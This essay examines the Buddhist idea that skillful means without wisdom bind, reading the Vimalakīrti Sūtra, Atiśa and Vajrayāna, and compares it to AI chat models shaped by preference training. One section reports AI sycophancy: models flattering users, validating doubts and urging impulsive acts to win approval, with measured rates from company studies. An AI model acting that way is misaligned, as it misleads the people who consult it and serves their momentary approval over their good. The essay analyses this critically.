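# Skillful Means Without Wisdom and the Risk of Manipulation, in Buddhist Teachers and AI Advisors

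## Skillful means, wisdom and the question of manipulation

*Upāya*, usually translated as "skillful means", is the Buddhist term for a method or teaching that a teacher fits to a particular listener to lead that listener toward awakening. It is central to Mahāyāna Buddhism, the family of traditions that includes Zen and Tibetan Buddhism. Mahāyāna thinkers pair it with *prajñā*, wisdom or insight, and hold that skill without wisdom binds people instead of freeing them. This raises the question of whether a teacher who reads an audience well but lacks deep insight ends up manipulating the people who come for help. Developers of AI chat models face a similar question, because they train their models partly on what users approve of, and users consult those models about their marriages, illnesses and religious doubts.

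Suppose a widow decides to sell her house three weeks after the funeral. She asks two friends, on different evenings, whether she is doing the right thing. Both tell her that of course she can't bear those rooms, that nobody gets to tell her how to grieve, and that the decision is hers. The first friend says this because she can see that the widow couldn't take in practical advice that night, and she plans to come back in a week to ask about the mortgage. The second says it because people like hearing such things and think well of whoever says them.

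A recording of the two evenings would show no difference between the friends. One could say they differ in motive, or in knowledge, since the first understands something about this widow and the second only something about widows in general. They also differ in what they would have said if the facts had been different. If the buyer were a known swindler, the first friend would have spoken up, and the second would have given the same answer as before. These differences usually occur together, but they don't have to. For example, a friend can mean well and still badly misjudge what a widow can bear, or be vain and still know her very well.

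In an old Buddhist story, Kisā Gotamī could not accept that her child was dead and carried the body about, asking for medicine. The Buddha told her to bring him a mustard seed, a common spice, from a house where nobody had ever died. She went from door to door, found that every household had lost someone, and came to see that death spares no one. Cheung (2015), in *Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya*, states plainly that the Buddha meant her to believe, falsely, that the errand could succeed. He also thinks the deception may deserve praise, and points out that the Buddha had perfect knowledge of his audience and the situation. The same errand would be a cruel trick if it came from a village healer who only wanted the woman gone from his door, even if she learned the same thing from it.

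### The Buddhist terms

Michael Pye's encyclopedia article *Upāya* (1987) gives the word's plain senses as "device", "stratagem" and "means". *Upāya-kauśalya* is the skill of choosing and using such a device well, though writers often use *upāya* for both. A *bodhisattva* is someone who seeks full awakening for the sake of all beings, and so always has a reason to become good at helping them.

*Prajñā* is direct understanding of how things are. For Mahāyāna Buddhists, that means above all understanding emptiness, and the glossary of 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon, defines it that way. Emptiness is the absence of any independent, fixed nature in persons and things; it does not mean that nothing exists. The widow's grief, the house as she sees it and her friend's picture of herself as a wise friend all depend on causes and on one another, and none has a fixed core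 apart from them. The glossary of the Tsadra Foundation, which supports the study of Tibetan Buddhism, describes the perfection of wisdom as taking no agent, object or action to be ultimately real. In teaching, these would be the teacher, the student and the teaching itself.

When Mahāyāna writers ask whether a teacher has wisdom, they mean realization, which is insight that has changed the person who has it. An examination in doctrine cannot establish realization, because a scholar can explain emptiness correctly and still seek the admiration of the class.

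Translators have made *upāya* sound better or worse than it does in Sanskrit, where, Cheung notes, its tone is neutral. The Tibetan rendering is a term of praise that monks sometimes receive as an ordination name. The full Chinese term includes a character meaning "good" or "virtuous", but the everyday short form, *fāngbiàn*, drops it and means only "method" or "convenient". In modern Japanese the same characters, read *hōben*, suggest something merely expedient. English has both "skillful means" and "expedient means", and the translator behind one entry in the 84000 glossary preferred "liberative art" because "art" suggests effectiveness more strongly. The choice matters to the argument because the term partly judges a reply in advance, favorably if it is "skillful means" and unfavorably if it is "expedient". "Adaptation" is a plainer word that covers any change in what someone says, or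 how they say it, to suit the listener, and leaves open whether the change helps.

### A device for teaching, and half of the path

*Upāya* also has two senses, and a writer can switch between them mid-argument without anyone noticing. In the narrower sense, it is a device for teaching others, like the mustard seed. The best-known example comes from the *Lotus Sūtra*, in which a father gets his children out of a burning house by promising them toy carts.

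In the wider sense, *upāya* is the whole practical side of the bodhisattva's path. Mahāyāna Buddhists commonly list six perfections for a bodhisattva: giving, ethics, patience, effort, meditation and wisdom. *Upāya* is the first five, provided the bodhisattva practices them with wisdom. Roger R. Jackson's *Upaya*, another encyclopedia article, extends the term to nearly any religious method that does not bear directly on wisdom, including ritual, and above all to the compassionate resolve to reach awakening for everyone's sake. On who has this skill, the Zen teacher Taigen Dan Leighton contrasts the *Lotus Sūtra*, where the Buddha's skillful means rest on an all-knowing eye, with the *Avataṃsaka Sūtra*, where skillful means are one of ten perfections that all bodhisattvas practice, including those far from full awakening.

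The two senses put different people at risk. Pye cites a passage from the early Perfection of Wisdom scriptures in which skill in means lets a bodhisattva enter deep meditative trance without being reborn, as a result, in a pleasant but spiritually useless heaven. The person at risk there is the meditator, and no student appears in the passage. So a proof that means without wisdom bind, in the wider sense, would show that someone's generosity or meditation can become another attachment, but not that this person's advice harms anyone else. Showing that may not take much more, since people who are attached to being generous tend to give whatever makes them feel generous. Pye himself would resist separating the two senses sharply. He writes that in Mahāyāna thought nobody can be an adept on the path without also being a benefactor of others. Still, a comparison with AI has to rest on the narrower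 sense, because a chat model adapts its words to listeners but has no path of practice on which to go astray.

### How approval gets into a chat model

*The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a study of an AI-written "sacred" text, starts from Buddhist scripture to compare the Buddha's speech with an AI assistant's. One Mahāyāna scripture lists sixty qualities of the Buddha's speech as it reaches those who want to hear it, including that it is agreeable, relevant, informative and inoffensive. The list could pass for an AI developer's specification for an assistant. The study adds that such a voice is hard to achieve, and includes the desire to please the user among the failings that prevent it.

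That failing has a lot to do with training. A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe for turning it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. They then collect people's judgments about which replies are better and use them to train a second program, the reward model, to score replies. Finally, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Preference training is a convenient name for this family of methods.

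The reward model has learned which replies the raters preferred. Lambert calls this a proxy, because a reply can score well without helping the user. He gives confident, wordy answers as one example.

Developers train chat models partly on human approval, and how much they rely on it varies. Lambert describes preference training as one stage among several, and for tasks such as mathematics developers can reward answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives examples of what the company tries to reward in ChatGPT, including answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that fit its written rules for model behavior, and that users like. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains that in some of the training for its model Claude, one copy of the model wrote pairs of replies to invented relationship problems,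 and another copy graded them against a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Chat models therefore learn to produce what their developers reward, which includes what users like but is not limited to it.

Giving too much weight to what users like leads to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with, flatters or validates a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces how the word's meaning has shifted, from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, to a 2022 account of models repeating back users' preferred answers, to the now popular definition, on which a sycophantic model favors replies that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. OpenAI used the word even more broadly for a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days in April 2025. That version flattered users, validated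 their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts, all of which a model can do without making a false statement.

Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% were requests for personal guidance, meaning questions about what the person should do in their own life. An automated grader flagged Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The grader was itself a Claude model and may have misjudged some conversations, and Anthropic measured less sycophancy in the models it released next. But of all the subjects, the rate was highest for spirituality, where a Buddhist teacher would need to take the most care.

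Sycophancy is harder to identify in a single reply than studies that count it suggest. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny of the user's premises or needed correction. Warmth alone does not count. The test is a sensible way to sort replies, but annotators apply it to the text of a conversation, so it would classify the widow's two friends the same way. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that the research they reviewed does not clearly separate sycophancy from personalization, the ordinary and welcome practice of fitting a reply to its user.

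An obvious way to tell the friends apart is by motive, but a model may not have one. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophancy" for this reason. A sycophant flatters in order to gain something, they argue, and a language model has nothing to gain and no notion of gain. They would call models "complacent" and keep "sycophantic" for the people who build them, if those people court users with agreeable machines. They also flatly deny that models have purposes of any kind, which is more than their point requires. Someone who thinks models have something like aims can still accept that a model may please people simply because training made pleasing replies more likely, with no plan behind any one of them. For a model, then, the question about the second friend's motive becomes a question about what its training rewarded and what it would have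 replied if the buyer had been a swindler.

### What counts as manipulation

A reply can fail someone without manipulating them. As a working definition, manipulation is influence that fails to respect or engage a person's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has run out of good reasons to offer Tonya and so tries charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging or threats to sulk. Such tactics fall between rational persuasion and coercion. Philosophers disagree about what they have in common. Some say they bypass reason, others point to trickery or pressure, and a few doubt that any single definition will fit.

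The working definition of manipulation does not require harm. Someone can manipulate a friend into giving up smoking, and the friend may be healthier and grateful. The listener's good, meaning what benefits the listener rather than what they like at the time, is therefore separate from whether their judgment was respected. The mustard seed errand served Kisā Gotamī's good. It is harder to say whether it respected her judgment, because she reached the conclusion herself, but through a task the Buddha knew she could not complete. The widow's second friend may fail in the opposite way, by not steering her toward anything in particular and leaving her no better off.

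### Three questions, and who answers them how

In this section, an adaptation counts as right if it serves the listener's good without manipulating them. The dispute over teachers and models then depends on three questions.

1. Is insight necessary for right adaptation? If it is, a kind and well-informed teacher who lacks realization will sooner or later misuse the skill, and so will any model that lacks it.
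2. Is insight sufficient? If it is, students of a realized teacher can set aside objections they would raise against anyone else. The stakes are high, since, as Jackson notes, Buddhists have appealed to skillful means to justify the behavior of spiritual masters, and military policies too.
3. Can anything else do the work of insight? Candidates include ethical rules, close knowledge of the listener and correction by other people, and, for a model, better targets in training. If some mixture of these is enough, insight is not strictly necessary, though it might still be the best thing for an advisor to have.

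The main positions are these:

- Means without insight are bondage, as the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra* has it, so a teacher needs wisdom before the skill is safe.
- Vajrayāna, the tantric form of Mahāyāna Buddhism, trains practitioners in means and wisdom together, as a single practice.
- Ordinary people can use skillful means, Cheung argues, if they examine what they really know about how to help and about whom they are helping.
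- A teacher's realization, or reputation for it, does not protect students unless ordinary ethical rules bind the teacher as well.
- A model that learns from approval will drift toward whatever pleases its users.
- A model could learn enough about people's good to advise them well with no realization at all.

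## The Mahāyāna case that means without wisdom bind

The *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*, a Mahāyāna scripture translated into Chinese by 188 CE, is the best-known source for the claim that skillful means without wisdom bind people. Vimalakīrti is a wealthy householder in the Indian city of Vaiśālī and a very advanced bodhisattva. He makes himself appear ill so that people will visit him, then talks to them about how little anyone can rely on a body. The Buddha asks his senior disciples to visit him, but they all decline because Vimalakīrti has corrected every one of them before. The bodhisattva Mañjuśrī finally agrees to go, and asks Vimalakīrti how a sick bodhisattva should manage his own mind.

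Vimalakīrti's remarks on means and wisdom are part of his answer to that question, so they begin as advice to a patient. In 84000's *The Teaching of Vimalakīrti* (2017), Robert Thurman translates *upāya* as "liberative art". Just before the lines on means and wisdom, Vimalakīrti warns against sentimental compassion, which wears a bodhisattva out over many lives of helping others. A bodhisattva whose compassion is free of sentimental attachment does not tire and can teach in a way that frees people. Vimalakīrti supports this with a saying of the Buddha that only someone free of bondage can release others from it.

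### Four combinations of means and wisdom

Vimalakīrti then goes through the ways in which a bodhisattva can have means and wisdom, together or apart.

| Combination | What the bodhisattva does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom without means | Meditates on emptiness, but neglects to build up merit and to help living beings mature | Bondage |
| Wisdom with means | Meditates on emptiness while doing that work | Liberation |
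| Means without wisdom | Does good deeds without dedicating them to awakening, and lives under the control of dogmatic convictions, passions, attachments, resentments and the habits behind them | Bondage |
| Means with wisdom | Dedicates good deeds to awakening, takes no pride in them, and gives up those convictions, passions, attachments, resentments and habits | Liberation |

Dedicating a good deed means directing its merit toward awakening rather than toward a smaller reward, such as a comfortable rebirth. A rich man who feeds the poor because he wants to be reborn richer has means without wisdom. The poor still benefit from the food, but he is not free from his own desire.

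In this definition, the bodhisattva himself is bound by what he clings to while doing good, and no student is mentioned. Vimalakīrti's remarks about compassion also concern the effect on the helper, who becomes exhausted if his compassion is sentimental.

A teacher with means but no wisdom is bound, and the Buddha says that a bound person cannot free others, so this teacher cannot free others. The reasoning is valid, and both premises are in the sūtra. But to free someone here means to release them from the whole cycle of birth and death. A teacher who cannot do that may still comfort a widow or talk a student out of taking on a bad debt. Failing to free people is also different from binding them more tightly, and even more different from manipulating them.

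Vimalakīrti also calls wisdom without means bondage, so the same reasoning counts against a teacher who has wisdom but lacks means. Citing him to show that insight is all a teacher needs leaves out this part of his teaching.

Earlier in the conversation, Mañjuśrī asks how to comfort a sick bodhisattva. Vimalakīrti answers that the visitor should tell the patient that the body is impermanent, but should not urge him to feel disgust for it. The visitor should say that the body is miserable, but not encourage the patient to take comfort in escaping from the world. He should tell the patient to confess his wrongdoing, but not merely to get away from it. Vimalakīrti wants the visitor to make the patient happy without omitting the bad news. Most of his advice pairs an unwelcome truth with a warning against the wrong conclusion this particular patient might draw from it, so the visitor has to understand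 the patient before he can choose his words.

### Pūrṇa and the young monks

Buddhist tradition remembers Pūrṇa, one of the disciples who refuse to visit Vimalakīrti, as the finest preacher among the Buddha's followers. Pūrṇa explains that he was once teaching some young monks in a forest when Vimalakīrti came up and told him to concentrate first, look into the monks' minds, and only then teach. Vimalakīrti said Pūrṇa was putting rotten food into a jeweled bowl and confusing sapphires with glass beads. According to Vimalakīrti, the monks had followed the Mahāyāna in earlier lives and had forgotten it. Pūrṇa was teaching them the disciples' path, whose goal is one's own release, and so was steering people who aspired to a great path onto a narrow one. Vimalakīrti said disciples like him were as good as blind from birth at judging how far listeners had developed.

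Vimalakīrti then entered a state of concentration that made the monks remember their former lives, in which they had served five hundred buddhas. He taught them, and they reached a stage from which they would never fall back. Pūrṇa concluded that people like him and his colleagues, who do not know others' thoughts and inclinations, cannot teach anyone.

The definition of means without wisdom leaves out the listener. Pūrṇa's story shows that a teacher has to know people before fitting a teaching to them, however well the teacher knows the doctrine. His sermon was wrong for those monks, even though every sentence in it may have been correct.

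Upāli, the disciples' expert on the monastic rules, tells a similar story. Two monks had broken a rule, were too ashamed to face the Buddha, and asked Upāli to relieve their anxiety. While he was giving them a religious talk, Vimalakīrti told him to stop making matters worse and to remove their remorse without confusing them. Vimalakīrti explained that nobody can find their offense inside the mind, outside it or in between, and that the nature of the mind never becomes defiled. The monks lost their anxiety. Insight plays a larger part here than in Pūrṇa's story, because Vimalakīrti comforts the monks by teaching them that their offense is empty.

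Both stories are also propaganda. The sūtra's composers had a layman outdo famous monks to show that the Mahāyāna is superior to the disciples' path. The stories vividly illustrate the claim about knowing one's listeners, but they are not evidence that teachers without Mahāyāna wisdom misjudge people.

Pūrṇa may also be a poor example of means without wisdom. The sūtra opens with thousands of monks around the Buddha, all of them arhats, people who have rid themselves of impurities and afflictions. If Pūrṇa is one of them, he should be free of the passions and resentments that define means without wisdom, yet he still misjudges his listeners. He seems closer to the opposite imbalance, having wisdom of a sort but not the means to use it on others.

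A defender could reply that arhats still have faint habits of passion, or that their wisdom is incomplete. The first reply has support in a later scene, where a goddess scatters flowers that stick to the disciples but fall off the bodhisattvas, and she blames such habits. But Pūrṇa mentions neither explanation. He says that disciples are not experts in judging people's faculties and that, unlike the Buddha, they are not always in a state of concentration.

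### From attachment to manipulation

A modern reader who wants to get from the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra* to a warning about manipulative teachers could argue as follows:

1. A teacher who has means without wisdom acts under the control of convictions, passions, attachments and resentments.
2. To teach people well, a teacher has to know their inclinations and faculties.
3. Attachment distorts what the teacher sees in a listener.
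4. A teacher who cannot see the listener's good puts something else in its place, usually the teacher's own wish to be admired, obeyed or proved right.
5. The teacher then uses skill with words to satisfy that wish, and treats the listener's judgment as something to get around.

Vimalakīrti states step 1, and step 2 comes from Pūrṇa's story. The modern reader adds the other three. The saying that a bound person cannot free others makes the conclusion feel natural but doesn't establish it. The saying implies that such a teacher will fail to liberate anyone, but doesn't specify what the teacher will do to them instead.

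Attachment plausibly distorts what a teacher sees. A teacher who wants to feel needed will tend to mistake a student's dependence for devotion, and one who resents a rival school will tend to hear that school's errors in students' questions. This is a claim about human psychology, and finding out how often it holds would require studying actual teachers.

The argument also has to explain how attachment could lead a teacher both to misjudge listeners and to manipulate them, since manipulation requires reading people accurately. If attachment ruined a teacher's perception altogether, the teacher would be clumsy, and bored or puzzled students would drift away. The argument therefore works only if attachment spoils some kinds of perception and leaves others alone, or even sharpens them.

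Buddhist lists of the Buddha's ten powers count knowledge of beings' inclinations and knowledge of their faculties as two separate powers, which suggests how that could happen. Inclinations are what people are drawn to. Faculties, in the usual list, are faith, energy, mindfulness, concentration and wisdom, which people have to different degrees and can develop. A vain teacher may be very good at noticing what students are drawn to, since this skill attracts students, but poor at judging what they could become. On this reading, step 3 should say only that attachment distorts the teacher's view of the listener's good, since the teacher may still see the listener's tastes very clearly.

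Vimalakīrti has both kinds of knowledge. In John McRae's *Vimalakirti Sutra*, another English translation, he understands the tendencies of beings' minds and can tell sharp faculties from dull ones. He attracts the angry with his patience and the lazy with his energy. He teaches forbearance among warriors and puts an end to arrogance among brahmans, the priestly class. He gives these groups what they lack. A flatterer with the same knowledge would have praised the warriors' courage and the priests' learning.

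The list of Vimalakīrti's attainments names wisdom, skill in means and understanding of other minds together. The list could describe one achievement with several aspects, or separate achievements that one man happens to have. The modern argument works only if they are closely connected, so that a teacher who lacks wisdom also lacks a proper understanding of listeners.

### What other scriptures add

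The idea that a bound person cannot free others has a parallel in the Pali canon, the scriptures of Theravāda Buddhism. In the *Sallekha Sutta*, the Buddha tells the monk Cunda that a man sinking in mud cannot pull out another man who is also sinking. In the same way, someone untamed and undisciplined cannot tame and discipline others. The discourse is about getting rid of a long list of faults, including cruelty, envy and deceit. The rescuer fails because he has not reformed his own character, and emptiness plays no part in the argument.

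This suggests that Buddhists in general, and not only Mahāyāna Buddhists, accept the claim about bondage. But their standards differ. An arhat has climbed out of the mud by the *Sallekha Sutta*'s standard, while Vimalakīrti thinks an arhat may still be unfit to teach a group of novices. So Buddhists who agree that a bound teacher cannot free anyone can still disagree about which teachers are bound.

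Teachers also adapted their messages to their audiences before there was a technical term for it. Tan's *Upaya Skillful means* quotes the scholar Richard Gombrich, who says that the term *upāya-kauśalya* is later than the Pali canon but that the ability it names is enormously important. Tan also quotes an 1899 comment on a disadvantage of the Buddha's method in the Pali dialogues. Because the Buddha starts from his opponent's position and uses his opponent's language, readers have to read between the lines to find out what he himself thinks. His listeners presumably had the same trouble, so when a teacher adapts his message, his own views can be as hard to discern if he is honest as if he is dishonest.

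The Perfection of Wisdom scriptures link skill to insight more directly. Dale Wright quotes two lines from them in *The Six Perfections*, in a passage that 500 Yojanas' *Wisdom* reproduces. According to one, bodhisattvas' skill in means comes forth from the perfection of wisdom, and according to the other, the perfection of wisdom contains it. If skill grows out of wisdom, a teacher without wisdom has at best a good imitation of skill.

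Wright goes further than the lines he quotes. He thinks that nobody can be skillful without a profound realization of emptiness, and that nobody can realize emptiness without developing skill in means. If each had to be complete before the other could start, no one would ever acquire either. The two claims are easier to accept if skill and insight grow together gradually, each making more of the other possible. But then a teacher with partial insight would have partial skill, and there would be no sharp line between teachers who can safely adapt and those who cannot.

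Wright's reading offers a reason why emptiness in particular should matter to a teacher, which the scriptural lines alone do not. He connects skill in means with the ability to question one's own language and see its effect on the mind. A teacher who takes "stubborn" to be what a student really is, and not a word for how the student behaved last week, will keep preparing lessons for a stubborn person. Someone who understands that neither the student nor the teaching has a fixed nature should find it easier to drop the label, and the lesson too when it isn't working. This is the best support I can reconstruct for the claim that lack of insight distorts a teacher's view.

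 It does not show that insight into emptiness is the only way to acquire that flexibility.

### Kamalaśīla and Atiśa

Two Indian masters who taught in Tibet repeated Vimalakīrti's formula and made it central to Tibetan Buddhism. Both were mainly concerned with something other than the claim about teachers, though readers often cite them to support it.

They use *upāya* mainly in its wider sense, for the practical side of the bodhisattva's own path. The *Akshayamatinirdesha*, another Mahāyāna scripture, available in English from Wisdom Library, also uses the wider sense. It describes expedient means as whatever a bodhisattva uses to bring about all the teachings of a Buddha. MacQueen (1972) found that the narrower sense, the ability to teach and lead others, was more common.

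Kamalaśīla, an eighth-century scholar, quotes Vimalakīrti in the first of his three works titled *Bhāvanākrama* ("Stages of Meditation"). In Martin Adam's translation, which the Tsadra Foundation sets beside the Sanskrit and Tibetan, method without wisdom and wisdom without method are "the bodhisattvas' bondage". The Sanskrit also has the possessive, so the bondage is clearly the bodhisattvas' own, and Kamalaśīla is telling them what will hold them back.

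Kamalaśīla wrote in the early 790s, when Buddhists in Tibet were arguing over whether awakening comes gradually or suddenly, and he defended the gradual path. His opponents, as he describes them, believed that a meditator who stops all thought has no need of good deeds. He therefore worried most about wisdom, or what passed for it, without means. He returns to the point in the second work, which Tsadra Foundation's *Bhāvanākrama of Kamalaśīla (2 of 3)* summarizes as teaching that buddhahood requires collections of both merit and wisdom.

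Atiśa, born in Bengal in 982, gives the clearest definitions in *Lamp for the Path to Enlightenment*, a poem he wrote for a king in western Tibet. He repeats that means and wisdom are bondage without each other, then defines wisdom as the understanding of emptiness and means as all the other virtuous practices. A second English version, from the Lama Yeshe Wisdom Archive, divides the two in the same way. Practitioners combine them to remove their own emotional and cognitive obscurations, which Atiśa says meditation on selflessness alone will not do.

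Here, as with Pye's meditator, the formula is a warning to people about their own progress. It does not imply that they will mislead anyone who asks them for advice. That conclusion still requires either the Buddha's saying about bound people or the modern reader's reasoning about distorted perception.

Atiśa complicates those steps. A few verses earlier he says that a person without the "higher knowledges" cannot work for the benefit of others, just as a bird whose wings have not grown cannot fly. These are extraordinary powers that Buddhists attribute to deep meditation, and the standard list includes knowing other people's minds. So Atiśa agrees with Vimalakīrti that a helper has to know those he helps. But he says that these powers come from calm abiding, a state of stable concentration, and that a meditator who has them must still practice wisdom to remove the obscurations.

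A person could then know other minds without having wisdom. The *Vimalakīrti Sūtra* is also consistent with this. Vimalakīrti tells Pūrṇa to concentrate before he looks into the monks' minds, and in another conversation he assumes that non-Buddhist ascetics have higher knowledges of their own. Atiśa counts every perfection except wisdom as means, and that includes concentration.

This undermines the claim that a teacher without wisdom will misread people, but it makes such a teacher more alarming. Someone with strong concentration and no insight could see exactly what a student hopes for and fears, while still wanting to be worshipped. The modern argument would be stronger if it replaced misperception as its main step with the danger that someone who understands a listener accurately will use that knowledge to serve their own attachments.

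Atiśa also sets modest requirements for a teacher who gives the bodhisattva vow. The teacher should know the ritual, keep the vow, and have the patience and compassion to give it to others. Atiśa does not list realization of emptiness. For anyone who has searched for such a teacher without success, he provides a ritual for taking the vow alone. Giving a vow is a more limited task than guiding someone's life, but at least for this task, Atiśa's criteria are competence and conduct, which a student has some hope of checking.

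### How to know that Vimalakīrti means well

Vimalakīrti deceives people. He pretends to be ill, and he lives like a rich man with a family while secretly practicing as strictly as a monk. He visits gambling houses and brothels. A neighbor who followed him around Vaiśālī might not be able to tell him from any other rich man.

Hamlin (1988), in *Magical Upāya in the Vimalakīrtinirdeśa-sūtra*, treats the sūtra's many miracles as a kind of skillful means, each of which disrupts people's ordinary view of things and lets them glimpse emptiness. He asks how we can be sure that someone who manipulates appearances in this way has good intentions, and finds two assurances in the text.

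Emptiness guides and limits the bodhisattva's use of means. When a bodhisattva sees all beings as empty, his compassion does not turn into clinging as he helps them. Hamlin calls emptiness a moral force that keeps the bodhisattva from backsliding.

The other concerns the people who see the magic. When Vimalakīrti brings thousands of enormous thrones into his small house, he explains that only people destined to be trained by such wonders can see them. In Hamlin's interpretation, what a person experiences depends partly on the magician and partly on that person's karma, the lasting effects of past actions. He concludes that karma guarantees that a bodhisattva's magic will never do harm, because everyone experiences it in a way that serves their own liberation.

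Both assurances explain why a real bodhisattva would not go wrong, but they don't help anyone recognize one. Learning that bodhisattvas are free of clinging doesn't tell a student whether a particular teacher is. The appeal to karma also seems to rule out in advance that skillful means could ever hurt a student. If a student is hurt, one has to say either that the act was not skillful means, which the student finds out too late, or that the injury was secretly good for the student, which abusive teachers can use as an excuse.

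In the sūtra's first chapter, Śāriputra, another senior disciple, notices that the world is full of impurities and wonders whether this reflects badly on the Buddha, whose mind is supposed to have purified it. The Buddha replies that blind people's failure to see the sun is not the sun's fault. He touches the ground with his toe, and the world appears covered in jewels. He explains that it is always like this, but that he shows it as impure to help lesser beings mature. Hamlin admires how economically the scene turns a challenge to the Buddha's good intentions into proof of his compassion. The scene works very well as drama, but the same method would be worthless for answering doubts about a living teacher, because it could turn any fault into evidence of skill.

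Readers of the sūtra can trust Vimalakīrti because the narrator tells them his motives and reports what happens to his listeners. After nearly every speech or miracle, some gods, monks or householders awaken or resolve to seek awakening. People with a living teacher have no such narrator, but they can watch what becomes of the students over time. This is slower and less certain, but it doesn't require them to see into the teacher's mind.

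### A skill for advanced bodhisattvas

One traditional response to these dangers is to restrict who may use skillful means, or even hear about them. The *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*, or "Skill in Means Sūtra", collects examples of the Buddha and other bodhisattvas using skillful means. In its most famous story, a ship's captain kills a robber about to murder five hundred passengers. Damien Keown, a scholar of Buddhist ethics, identifies this sūtra as the one in which skillful means allow bodhisattvas to break moral precepts. The sūtra ends by telling the listener to keep the teaching secret.

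The two translations Cheung prints differ in how strict the ending is. The version by Garma Chang and colleagues, from Chinese, forbids the listener to speak of the teaching to inferior people, and adds that ordinary people cannot learn the skill and have no use for it. Mark Tatz's version, from two Tibetan sources, also excludes inferior beings with little merit, but on the grounds that they are untrained in the skill and do not need it. Only one of his sources mentions "common persons" at this point.

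Cheung wonders whether Keown, who relied on Chang's version, would have taken a softer view if Tatz's had been available to him. Perhaps he would, since untrained people can be trained. But Tatz's version also says that only a great bodhisattva should receive this training, so it permits ordinary people no more than Chang's does, even though it describes their abilities less harshly. As far as Cheung knows, Buddhists have still copied and distributed the sūtra openly. He reads the call for secrecy as both a genuine warning and a rhetorical device.

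Peggy Morgan, writing on Buddhist ethics, bases the restriction on the stages of the bodhisattva path. Several Mahāyāna scriptures place skill in means at the seventh stage, and Morgan concludes that it belongs to people who are already perfect in ethics and insight. In her reading, the stories show what buddhas and great bodhisattvas do, not a path for everyone. Keown similarly says the stories call for "interpretation rather than simple imitation." Because Morgan requires both ethics and insight, a teacher with deep insight but poor conduct would not qualify, and her position does not support the idea that realization excuses bad behavior.

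Not all the scriptures support her view. Gene Reeves, a scholar of the *Lotus Sūtra*, points out that bodhisattvas who are not especially advanced use skillful means in that text. Hamlin reads the *Lotus* nearly the opposite way, as reserving the skill for buddhas, and thinks the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra* extends it to bodhisattvas. Hamlin ends by describing Vimalakīrti as a character whom ordinary disciples can hope to emulate, and Cheung quotes this remark to support his own view that ordinary people can use the skill with care.

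Morgan and Keown are most convincing about acts that would be wrong if anyone else did them, such as deceiving a student or breaking a precept for someone's benefit. Justifying these acts depends on knowing how they will affect the other person, and if the teacher is mistaken, he has done wrong without the benefit that was supposed to justify it. Their restriction is much less plausible for adapting everyday teaching to the listener. A monk has to explain karma differently to a child and to a philosopher, and he could teach neither if he had to reach the seventh stage first.

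## How Vajrayāna pairs means and wisdom

Vajrayāna ("Thunderbolt Vehicle" or "Diamond Vehicle"), or tantric Buddhism, began in India and survives mainly in Tibetan Buddhism and some Japanese schools. Its practitioners receive initiation from a teacher, or guru, and then recite mantras, make ritual gestures and visualize themselves as buddhas, often hoping to reach awakening in a single lifetime.

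Vajrayāna teachers accept Vimalakīrti's warning against having means or wisdom alone, and they pair the two in what a practitioner holds, looks at and imagines.

### Vajra and bell, father and mother

In Tibetan rituals, a practitioner holds a vajra in the right hand and a bell in the left. The vajra is a short metal scepter with a ribbed head at each end, and it takes its name from the thunderbolt of the Indian god Indra. It stands for skillful means, and the bell stands for wisdom. The hollow of the bell represents emptiness, from which the sound rises and into which it fades.

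The same pairing appears in the image Tibetans call *yab-yum* ("father-mother"), in which a male deity embraces a female partner sitting on his lap. He represents compassion and skillful means, and she represents insight.

Shingon and Tendai, the Japanese schools that preserve esoteric Buddhism, have a pair of mandalas, which are diagrams of buddhas and their attendants laid out like the plan of a palace. The Womb Realm mandala represents the compassion of the cosmic buddha Mahāvairocana, and the Vajra Realm mandala represents his indestructible wisdom. The vajra is therefore linked to wisdom here, whereas in Tibetan practice the vajra held in the right hand represents skillful means. The womb is linked to compassion, though someone used to the Tibetan couple might connect it with the female figure and so with insight.

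The meanings also shift within a single tradition. In the *Hevajra Tantra*, a scripture from about the ninth or tenth century, the deity Hevajra answers questions from his followers. In 84000's *Hevajra, King of Tantras* (2025), he explains that the first syllable of his name expresses great compassion and "vajra" expresses wisdom. He sorts the channels of the body and the letters of the alphabet into the same two groups.

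| Pair | Means or compassion | Wisdom |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan ritual objects | Vajra | Bell |
| Father-mother couple | Male figure | Female figure |
| Hevajra's name | *He* | *Vajra* |
| Two main channels of the subtle body, in the *Hevajra Tantra* | *Rasanā* | *Lalanā* |
| Letters, in the *Hevajra Tantra* | Consonants | Vowels |
| Japanese mandalas | Womb Realm | Vajra Realm |

A practitioner has to know the doctrine already to tell which half is which, so nobody could work it out from these objects. The history of the mandalas doesn't prove the doctrine either. Shingon Buddhists understand the two mandalas as parts of a single whole, but they come from two scriptures that Indian Buddhists composed independently, in different regions. Someone in China, perhaps the monk Huiguo (746–805), later joined the mandalas.

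### What union adds

The Sanskrit term for the union of means and wisdom is *yuganaddha*, "yoked together". The Indian tantric master Anaṅgavajra wrote a treatise on this union, the *Prajñopāyaviniścayasiddhi*, whose title joins the words *prajñā* (wisdom) and *upāya* (means). He compares the mingling of the two to that of water and milk. *Tattva, vrata, caryā*, an article on a related treatise, quotes his statement that his mind is filled with compassion and that he offers the book to deluded people so that they can acquire "the gem that is reality". By that account, the book is itself a skillful means of leading people toward wisdom.

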